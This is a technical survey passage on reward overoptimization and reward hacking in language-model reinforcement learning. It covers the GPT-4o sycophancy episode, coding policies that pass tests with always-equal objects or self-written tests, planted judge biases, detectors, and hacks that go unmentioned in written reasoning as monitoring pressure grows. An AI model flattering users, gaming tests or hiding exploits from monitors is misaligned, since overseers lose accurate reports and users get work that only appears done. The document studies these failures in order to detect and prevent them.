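Developers' measurements miss some declines in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, rigid or sycophantic even when nobody can measure any reward hacking. The best-known example in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

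OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

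Changing the weights on two rewards can reverse what training encourages. Suppose flattery lowers the primary reward by one point and raises the reward from ratings by two. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.7 points. At 60%, it raises the total by 0.2 points, and every update from then on favours it.

Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked in the moment, and scores on an evaluation that shares the reward's bias will rise along with the reward.

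The case is good evidence that a reward can favour behaviour its designers would reject, and that such behaviour can get past professional review. It provides almost no evidence about training length, because OpenAI's account contains no reward curve, step count or comparison between earlier and later checkpoints. If the mix of rewards was wrong, flattery could have increased from the first update, and a shorter run might only have produced a milder version of the same fault. It is also unclear from the account how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

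### Refreshing the reward model

The most direct repair is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score rises by

b d log k

In the example, using one reward model gives no gain at d = 20.1, while using four in succession would give a gain of 2.8. This calculation assumes that a and b stay constant and that the stages' distances add up. The benefit grows more slowly as k increases. At a fixed total distance, going from one reward model to two adds 0.69bd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29bd.

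Simulations with a gold reward model gave broadly similar results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased with each round and that improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most robust procedure was to restart each round from the original policy instead of continuing from the latest one. Restarting discards behavior that the policy learned from an earlier reward model's mistakes, but it also leaves less room for optimization.

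New human labels are slow and costly, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more from the old ones. Their method retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs that resemble what the current policy writes. The weight of a pair is

w = π(A) π(B) / (π₀(A) π₀(B))

where A and B are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. In the earlier example, the longest explanations in the sample would count most, and the fitted line would become flatter. The method can't learn that quality falls beyond 300 words, however, because the sample contains no explanation that long.

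They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with an eight-billion-parameter gold model. Pythia-1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences instead, the win rates were 57.0% and 70.4%. The full method also makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty each time it retrains the reward model, and resets the value network (PPO's baseline predictor) and the optimizer. A single-seed comparison separates the effects of some of these changes.

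| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave about two thirds of the total improvement. The weights may have contributed little, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that has become a million times less likely therefore loses only about 1.4% of its weight. Some of the remaining gain could come from retraining itself, since a second reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. Retraining without weights would test this.

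### Using the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues keep most of the reward model frozen and give it the policy's internal activations for each answer as an additional input. After every policy update, they train the layer that produces the score and a small module that reads these activations. The activations are meant to provide information about how the policy has changed. In their tests, the activations differed between normal answers and answers that exploited the reward.

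Adding the activations as input raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO and from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO. Replacing the activations with random noise reduced the RLOO result to 25.4%, so the improvement did not come merely from adding parameters. The reward model's accuracy on 1,024 held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

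Those pairs come from a fixed dataset, so they do not directly measure accuracy on the policy's latest answers. The method collects no new human judgments. In each group, it labels the highest-reward answer as preferred and the lowest-reward answer as rejected. If the reward model already scores apologies higher than other answers, training it on these labels would widen the gap.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that late in training the reward model gave nearly identical scores to the answers in a group. They added a loss that makes the scores more distinct, and removing this loss lowered the win rate by 2.2 points. But the loss divides the scores by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, so it can also magnify errors, although they argue that the errors cancel on average.

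### Disagreement as a warning

Another approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward for answers on which their scores disagree. Suppose three models give an apologetic answer 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and a plain one 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The apologetic answer scores higher under the first model alone, but if each answer receives its lowest score, the plain one scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. In simulations, this kind of conservative scoring reduces overoptimization, even when a quarter of the preference labels are wrong.

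The protection fails when the models share a mistake. If all three were trained on the same data and learned that apologies are good, they will all give apologies high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Ackermann and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) look for imbalance within a single preference model. Their model compares answers along three learned axes, which correspond roughly to qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The method normalizes the advantages on each axis separately before combining them. A controller tracks each axis's share of the variation between answers, on the theory that an axis's share will grow if the policy exploits it. The controller measures drift as the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial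 ones.

For example, if the shares start equal and move to 60%, 20% and 20%, the drift is 0.15, below the controller's threshold of 0.2. If they move to 80%, 10% and 10%, the drift is 0.46, so the controller lowers the weight of the dominant axis, raises the other two and strengthens the KL penalty. At full strength, one correction would change the three weights from 1 each to about 0.18, 1.41 and 1.41.

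Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight rollouts per prompt. When they used GRPO with an ordinary single-score reward model, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked early and had fallen back to 41.9% by the third epoch. Their own method, which uses several axes, reached 56.5%. A version with one axis reached 44.2%, so most of the difference came from having several.

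The controller mattered more as training continued. After one epoch, it changed the win rate by at most 0.6 points. The win rate was 3.7 points higher with the controller than without it after three epochs, and 8.7 points higher after five. With a smaller preference model, the difference after five epochs was 10.9 points. Runs with the controller stayed within about half a point of their peak through epoch five, while runs without it declined.

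It is less clear that the controller works for the stated reason. After three epochs without it, drift had reached only 0.11 with the larger preference model and 0.18 with the smaller one, both below the 0.2 threshold that triggers a correction. Drift may have briefly crossed that threshold during the runs. All the runs used the same base policy and preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers.

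The controller also cannot detect a mistake that affects all three axes equally, because their shares would not change. Umer and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that the method cannot restore a quality the preference model does not represent. If no axis measures whether an apology is necessary, the policy can keep apologizing unnecessarily while the measured drift stays near zero.

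## When reward hacking begins

Overoptimization of a learned reward tends to build up gradually, but reward hacking often seems to start abruptly, after a hundred or more steps of ordinary progress. One explanation is that an exhausted reward signal helps cause hacking, which spreads once the policy has run out of legitimate ways to raise its reward.

### One exploit in a group of eight

Suppose only one of eight rollouts on a programming problem uses an exploit, such as rewriting the tests so that they always pass. The exploit's advantage depends on how the other seven score.

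| Seven honest rollouts | Exploit's reward | Exploit's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All fail (0) | 1 | +2.65 |
| Four pass, three fail | 1 | +0.77 |
| Six pass, one fails | 1 | +0.38 |
| All pass (1) | 1 | 0 |
| A judge scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.46 |
| A judge scores them all 0.5 | 0.6 | +2.65 |

In the last two rows, the exploit is a phrase that adds 0.1 to the score of an otherwise average answer. The phrase has a modest effect when the honest answers differ in quality, but when they all score 0.5, it creates the only difference in score within the group, and GRPO gives it the largest advantage possible among eight rollouts.

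With pass/fail rewards, exhaustion should encourage hacking on problems the policy always fails, because the exploit is the only way to earn a reward there. On problems the policy always solves, the exploit earns nothing extra, so exhaustion shouldn't encourage it. Hacking can still spread to those problems through the shared parameters, and the reward won't discourage it there as long as the exploit passes.

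### Why a late start does not prove exhaustion

An advantage has no effect until the policy samples the exploit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this with an equation from evolutionary biology. If T is the share of answers with some trait, one update changes it by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability. If 1% of answers use an exploit and the update makes each of them 5% more likely, the share rises by 0.05 percentage points. If no answer uses it, the covariance is zero and the share stays at zero.

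Steady growth from a small share can look like a sudden change. Suppose a policy exploits a loophole in 0.1% of its rollouts, and each update multiplies the odds of exploiting by 1.05. The rate reaches 1% after 47 steps, 10% after 97 and 50% after 142. Someone watching the curve would see little exploitation for about 100 steps and then a rapid rise to most rollouts, even though nothing about the honest answers changed.

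*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policies also hack because high scores are often easier to reach through a proxy's blind spots. If so, a policy could start hacking while it still had plenty of room to improve at the intended task.

### A coding policy that learned to fool its tests

The best evidence for exhaustion comes from a coding experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete test suite, which was not used in the reward, measured true quality. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least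 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy climbed to 0.86. Beigi and colleagues define sustained onset as the first checkpoint at which the hack rate is at least 25% for two evaluations in a row. Onset occurred near step 164, and the hack rate eventually approached 65%.

Honest improvement therefore stopped about 64 steps before sustained hacking began, as the exhaustion account predicts. But the peak could also be an early effect of the flawed reward. Before outright hacks became dominant, solutions that passed the incomplete test suite but only part of the complete one became more common. Training may have favoured these partial solutions over better ones that earned no more reward.

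A later test gives some evidence that the policy had been close to the limit of what it could achieve honestly, at least in a run of this length. At about step 180, the researchers copied the policy and began using the complete suite to reward the copy. Its hack rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, and the share of solutions that did well on both suites recovered toward 49%.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for warning signs by showing each checkpoint a fixed set of solutions and asking whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make them accept it. Two other models graded the replies. The policy's judgments of correctness crossed the warning threshold at step 27, its predictions about the tests at step 47, and its explanations of exploits at step 103. A coding model could learn to judge correctness and predict test results without ever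 hacking, so explaining exploits is the sign most specific to hacking. It appeared at about the same time as the peak in true quality.

The probes helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Beigi and colleagues combined the three grades into one score, the share of known hacks on which the policy did well on all three questions. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, those with high scores had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Removing the related directions from the policy's internal activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and reduced ordinary coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%.

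In one example from the paper, the policy was already using the always-equal object exploit at step 40, about 60 steps before its true pass rate peaked. Its reasoning at that point presented the exploit as a valid solution. By step 140, its reasoning stated that the program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. One example does not establish how common such exploits were at step 40.

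After 80 steps on the complete suite, only 3% of the copy's solutions were hacks. The researchers then restored the flawed reward, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Exhaustion alone does not explain the difference in speed, because honest performance had levelled off before hacking began in both cases. A more natural explanation is that the policy had already learned the exploit and was still using it in 3% of its solutions.

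Another copy received random rewards from step 180. Its rate of hack-like solutions stayed between 4% and 7%, and over 70 steps its combined probe score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level of an honest policy. An uninformative reward did not sustain hacking. When the researchers instead closed two of the three loopholes, hacks using the remaining one reached 49% to 61% of solutions within 60 steps.

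### Judges with a planted bias

If reward hacking began when the reward signal was exhausted, different exploits in the same task should take over at about the same time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment that allows this comparison. One judge model scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a 0.5 bonus if the answer has a chosen feature. The first judge's score serves as the measure of true quality.

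Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). Each run had one bias, toward particular words, blessings or reassuring phrases, self-praise, or a three-part format.

Reward hacking is considered to have begun when two conditions hold at once. The average gap between the proxy and the rubric score must reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, meaning 16% to 24% of answers are earning the bonus. The feature must also appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring answers. Both measures are smoothed over five steps. Each of the 12 pairs of thresholds gives an onset, and the most common one is used.

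| Task and bias | Onset step | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, reassuring tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

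Hacking never began in two further runs, one with a reassuring tone on VerInstruct and the other with the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

In CHERRL's HealthBench runs, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 460 with the same model, questions and rubric, so exhaustion of the honest task cannot explain every onset. Honest improvement was also still possible in the runs that hacked early. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the runs with tone and word biases ended at 43.2 and 44.4. But the exploit earned a bonus on top of the rubric score, which gave it an advantage from the start, so CHERRL is weaker evidence about test suites where an exploit earns no more than an honest success.

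The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value of 0.53 means the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones. Features with lower ratios generally took longer to spread. This agrees with the covariance equation, because rewarding good answers also rewards whatever tends to accompany them. The odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is, so rarity could also explain some of the late onsets.

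After onset, most exploits spread quickly, with use of the feature rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for this format, it complied only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format spread at about the same rate whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. GRPO's normalization may explain this, since once the bonus outweighs the other differences in a group, increasing it hardly changes the advantages.

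Known onsets can also be used to test detectors. An AI agent was the most accurate. It compared early and late answers in the training log, proposed shortcuts and ran its own analyses. It found hacking in all six runs and missed the onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of its error came from the format run, whose onset also varied most with the thresholds. General-purpose coding agents also found every case but missed the onset by an average of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed points in each run, without comparing them across time, and detected hacking in only three of the six runs. Giving them the proxy score did not help. All these detectors worked on finished logs, which is easier than raising an alarm during training.

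### Predicting onset before training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In the earlier example, where the odds of exploiting grow by 5% per step, this puts onset at step 142. A 25% threshold puts it at step 119, and the policy would reach CHERRL's lowest gap threshold at about step 108. Onset steps from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

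The study covers 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() but did not show it, so the policy could write its own version with easier tests. A pass earned the same reward whether it came from the real tests or from the policy's own. A correct solution could still count as a hack if it came with a harmful version of the tests.

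A higher initial hacking rate did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. Slower growth can outweigh a higher starting rate. In the growth example, a policy that starts at 0.1% and whose odds of exploiting grow by 5% per step reaches a 50% hacking rate in 142 steps. A policy that starts at 1% but whose odds grow by 2.5% per step takes 186 steps. The growth rate depends on the learning rate, the competition from honest answers and how easily exploiting spreads between problems. Starting from the same policy, Deng and colleagues changed when onset occurred by changing the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate.

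More rollouts per problem could make reward hacking begin earlier. A default step used 256 rollouts, so an exploit with a 0.1% probability in each rollout has a 23% chance of appearing at least once. With four times as many rollouts, the chance is 64%.

Hacking also took over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers are scarce in the late, hard part of such a run and compete only weakly with exploits, though they did not isolate the cause. This finding is the closest their results come to supporting exhaustion, and the possible explanation fits the group of eight, where the exploit's advantage is largest when every honest rollout fails.

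SimHack is a small simulator that predicts when reward hacking will begin without running the target training. It assigns each problem probabilities for a correct answer, a hack and some other failure. At each simulated step, it samples outcomes, calculates approximate GRPO advantages, and updates the probabilities for all problems. It learns from earlier runs how much a hack on one problem increases hacking on others. The most influential problems were not simply those with the most hacks. On one of these problems, the policy's code returned memorized answers for three inputs and 0 for everything else.

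Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight training recipes for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.85. For comparison, using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five more gave an average error of 23.5%, so chance has a large effect on when hacking takes over.

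Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, most likely because hacking never reached half and every run received the final step as its onset. Including this recipe probably makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Without it, their average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The simulator also helped choose the order of problems. Four orderings that it predicted would be safer delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% relative to four ordinary ones. All these tests used the same pool of problems. The simulator also needs samples from the new starting policy and examples of hacking from earlier runs, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has yet seen.

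### Separating exhaustion from discovery

These studies suggest that exhaustion speeds up hacking but does not have to come first. The policy must first sample an exploit. How quickly the exploit then spreads depends partly on the competing honest answers, and it can spread faster when few of them succeed. CHERRL's early onsets and the exploit at step 40 in Beigi and colleagues' example show that hacking can start while the policy is still making honest progress.

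An experiment could separate these causes by varying them independently. Researchers would train a policy with a secure test suite, saving one copy while it was still improving and another after its true pass rate had levelled off. They would then train each copy briefly on examples of the same exploit until it used the exploit in 1% of rollouts, so that neither had a head start. Finally, they would open the loophole for both copies and continue training them on the same problems, with the same learning rate and number of rollouts.

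If exhaustion matters, the odds of exploiting should grow faster in the copy that has levelled off. If discovery is the main constraint, both copies should now reach onset at about the same time, and copies without the examples should take much longer. The analysis should separate results by problem, because exhaustion through repeated failure and exhaustion through success should have opposite effects under a pass/fail reward. Each condition would need at least ten runs, given how much onset varied in SimHack. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that could help, which measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

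### Hacks missing from the written reasoning

The experiment would have to identify hacks from the solutions, because the policy's written reasoning can misrepresent when hacking began or show no sign of it. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, about a third of the exploit knowledge that the policy revealed under direct questioning did not appear in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a more striking example. Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

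Over the run, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. Counting those terms would therefore have suggested that hacking was becoming rarer. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

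Silent hacks can also delay an alarm. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when 25% of answers contain a hack that the reasoning mentions. If 11.2% of hacks are silent, the true hack rate must reach 28% before the alarm sounds. If 36.4% are silent, it must reach 39%. If the odds of hacking grow by 5% per step, the alarm would come about 3 steps late in the first case and 14 in the second. If the share of silent hacks rose fast enough, the alarm might never come.

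## Limiting how far the policy can move

A limit on how far the policy can move can restrain reward hacking that nobody has recognized, but it also restrains useful learning. Some limits apply to each update, and others apply to the total distance from a reference model. Only a limit on total distance can stop small changes in each batch from adding up to a large one.

### Limits on each update

Training estimates the effect of an update from answers the old policy wrote, and the estimate gets worse as the new policy moves away from the old one. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) therefore maximizes the estimated improvement while capping the divergence between the two policies.

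Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the underlying guarantee to language models. Let D be the largest total variation at any token, meaning the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For answers of up to T tokens with rewards between 0 and 1,

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2T(T − 1)D²

With 1,000 tokens and D = 0.001, the subtracted term is about 2, which is twice the largest possible improvement. Reducing this term to 0.01 would require a D of about 0.00007. Practical trust regions are based on the theorem's idea, but they are much looser, so its guarantee doesn't apply to them.

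TRPO takes a lot of computation for large models, so PPO and GRPO use clipping instead. But clipping depends on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability under the policy that generated the current batch, so the ratio returns to 1 with each new batch. Suppose a token starts at a probability of 0.1% and each batch raises that probability by 20%, just reaching the usual upper limit of 1.2. The token passes 50% after 35 batches, and clipping never removes an update. With an upper limit of 1.28, it could pass 50% in 26 batches.

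Even within a batch, a ratio can move past the clipping limit, because updates for other tokens change the shared parameters. A steady push like the one *Two Clocks* inferred from collapse times could continue indefinitely inside the clipping range.

### Where a KL penalty brings the policy to rest

A KL penalty keeps the same starting point throughout the run. For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

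Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all answers y. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

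where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers a and b, it follows that

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the outputs return to their proportions under the reference model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) reaches the same result for whole classes of equally rewarded outputs.

Suppose the reference model solves 17 × 24 by one correct method 42% of the time and by another 28% of the time, and makes a mistake 30% of the time.

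| Rewards and penalty | First method | Second method | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for correct answers, β = 1 | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| 1 for correct answers, β = 0.3 | 59.1% | 39.4% | 1.5% |
| 1 for correct answers, β = 0.1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.002% |
| The same reward for everything, any β | 42% | 28% | 30% |

The two correct methods keep their three-to-two ratio in every row. If a policy has drifted to using them 95% and 5% of the time and all its rollouts are correct, the reward has no gradient, and the penalty pulls the mix back toward 60% and 40%. The penalty also pulls some probability back toward the mistake, until failures reappear and the reward pushes against them.

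Without the penalty for moving away from a reference model, random sampling and the order of the updates determine how often the policy produces each of several equally rewarded outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an alternative to using a reference model. It divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes equally rewarded outcomes equally likely.

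The tie has to be exact or nearly exact. If the first method succeeds 99% of the time and the second 98%, a β of 0.04 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the policy by 1.28, but a β of 0.001 multiplies it by 22,000.

Many implementations also apply a slightly different penalty from the one in the formula. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA on unusually long training runs, gives the common estimate of the KL divergence for a sampled answer as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. Its average is correct, but its gradient, averaged over the policy's samples, is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that direction:

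π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Equally rewarded answers still keep the reference proportions. Inferior answers keep more probability than under the usual formula. With β = 0.1, the mistake in the example keeps 2.8% instead of 0.002%. But the paper also proves that the combined probability of all answers other than the best one is at most β/Δ times what it was in the reference model, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward. With a small β, one strategy can therefore still take over whenever it is measurably better.

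Neither formula predicts how many steps the policy takes to get there. The penalty's pull grows as the policy drifts, but while it is much weaker than the noise in the gradient, it can take thousands of steps to have a visible effect. Many runs end after a few hundred.

### How normalization weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ but usually leaves the KL penalty undivided. Maximizing r/σ − β KL is the same as maximizing r − βσ KL, so the effective penalty coefficient is βσ. When σ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the penalty becomes 50 times weaker relative to the reward.

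The table's last column shows how strongly the optimum favours an answer that scores 0.01 higher than another, for β = 0.04 and a fixed σ.

| σ of the rewards | Effective penalty | Factor in favour of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 0.04 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 70 billion |

This undermines tie-breaking in RLHF, where a reward difference of 0.01 may be only the reward model's error. The penalty would otherwise keep the mix close to the reference model's, but the division makes that error determine the outcome.

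Rewards of 0 and 1 are much safer. A mixed group of eight cannot have a σ below 0.33, and in groups whose rewards are all equal, only the penalty acts. Averaged over all groups of eight, the effective penalty is 0.54β when the policy is right half the time, 0.43β at 90% accuracy and about 0.38β as accuracy approaches 100%. As accuracy rises, each rare failure gets more weight, but more groups have no reward gradient, and the two effects nearly cancel. Larger groups lose this protection. For a choice between two answers, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in the limit of large groups, the policy ends up always choosing the same answer if β is small enough.

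Some implementations subtract the KL term from each rollout's reward before normalizing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that σ then divides both the task reward and the KL term, so their relative weight stays at β. This causes a problem in groups where every answer is correct. The rewards in such a group differ only in their KL terms, and normalization magnifies those differences at almost any β, just as it magnifies differences in a length penalty.

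Dropping the division restores the intended penalty, but a β tuned with the division in place can then make the penalty too strong. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of route planning for self-driving cars, notes that rewards between 0 and 1 never have a σ above 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight relative to the penalty. Its method divides by a fixed constant instead of σ.

Another remedy is to adjust β during the run. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes the controller from the first RLHF work on language models, which compares the measured KL divergence with a target and changes β by at most 2% per step. The controller would need about 200 steps to offset a 50-fold loss of strength. Most developers have since gone back to using a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, none.

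### Trust regions for single tokens

Much of the newer work improves the limits on each update. Qi and colleagues argue that PPO's ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks further increases, although the probability has risen by only about 1 percentage point. A drop from 99% to 80% is 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still within the usual lower limit of 0.8.

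Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) first estimates how much the whole distribution for the next token has changed. The simplest version bases this estimate on the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, DPPO drops the update, but only when it would move the policy further away from the old one. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) explains that updates leading back toward the old policy don't push it out of the trust region.

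Qi and colleagues tested stability in a setting close to reward exhaustion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO did, but two methods without a trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates.

In a narrower experiment, the researchers traced the collapse to a few updates. They started from an unstable method and blocked only those updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 50 percentage points. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. Blocking them stabilized training, but raising the threshold to 80 points did not. Late training provides many chances for such updates, because lone failures get large negative advantages and the policy assigns high probability to most of their tokens.

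Stability also depended on which probabilities the change was measured from. Training systems often generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. When Qi and colleagues measured change from probabilities recomputed by the second program, the discrepancy grew and training collapsed. Training remained stable when they used the probabilities from which the first program had generated the answers.

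DPPO's limit still resets with every batch, and it lets the probabilities of rare tokens change more than clipping does. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, a token's probability could rise from 0.1% to 50% in five batches, compared with 35 under clipping. That may be why DPPO learns faster, but it also leaves the policy freer to drift over a long run.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces the limit by adjusting the new policy's token distributions instead of dropping updates. When the distribution for a token has moved too far, the method finds the closest distribution that stays within a set KL divergence of the old one. This is a weighted geometric average of the old and new distributions. If the old policy splits its probability 50–50 between two tokens and the new one 90–10, an equal weighting gives 75–25. The loss uses this projected distribution, and an extra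 term pulls the model toward it. To save memory, the method keeps only the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 10, which cover 99.999% of the probability.

The table gives average success rates for Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics benchmarks, after training with five algorithms.

| Algorithm | With clipping | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| Dr. GRPO | 54.9% | 54.6% |
| PPO | 50.8% | 59.1% |
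| REINFORCE++ | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| GSPO | 0.0% | 58.0% |

The gain with GRPO is small here, though it was 5 points on held-out problems from the training collection. The projection also preserved more entropy. Becker and colleagues state that it ties the policy to its previous step, not to a fixed reference.

Both methods apply the same limit at every position in an answer. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the change accumulated over the answer so far. If the early tokens have already changed a lot, the later ones are allowed to change less, because an early change affects the context for everything after it.

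### Limits on whole answers

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole answers. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the ratio as

s = (π(y)/π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

where |y| is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and it stays much closer to 1 than the ratio of a single token. Their clipping limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the upper limit allows the probability of the whole answer to grow by a factor of 1.49. For 10,000 tokens, it allows a factor of 55.

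GSPO clipped a share of tokens about a hundred times larger than GRPO did, yet it learned faster. It was also stable when training a mixture-of-experts model, which GRPO could train only with an additional technique. Such a model sends each token through only some of its parts, and about 10% of the chosen parts changed after each update, making the token ratios erratic. Zheng and colleagues also report that collapse under GRPO was often irreversible, even when they went back to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings.

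The improvement from combining importance weights with clipping has been attributed to more accurate weighting of old answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this explanation by removing the weights and keeping the clipping. The learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped, so most of the improvement seems to come from clipping, which limits how far the policy can move.

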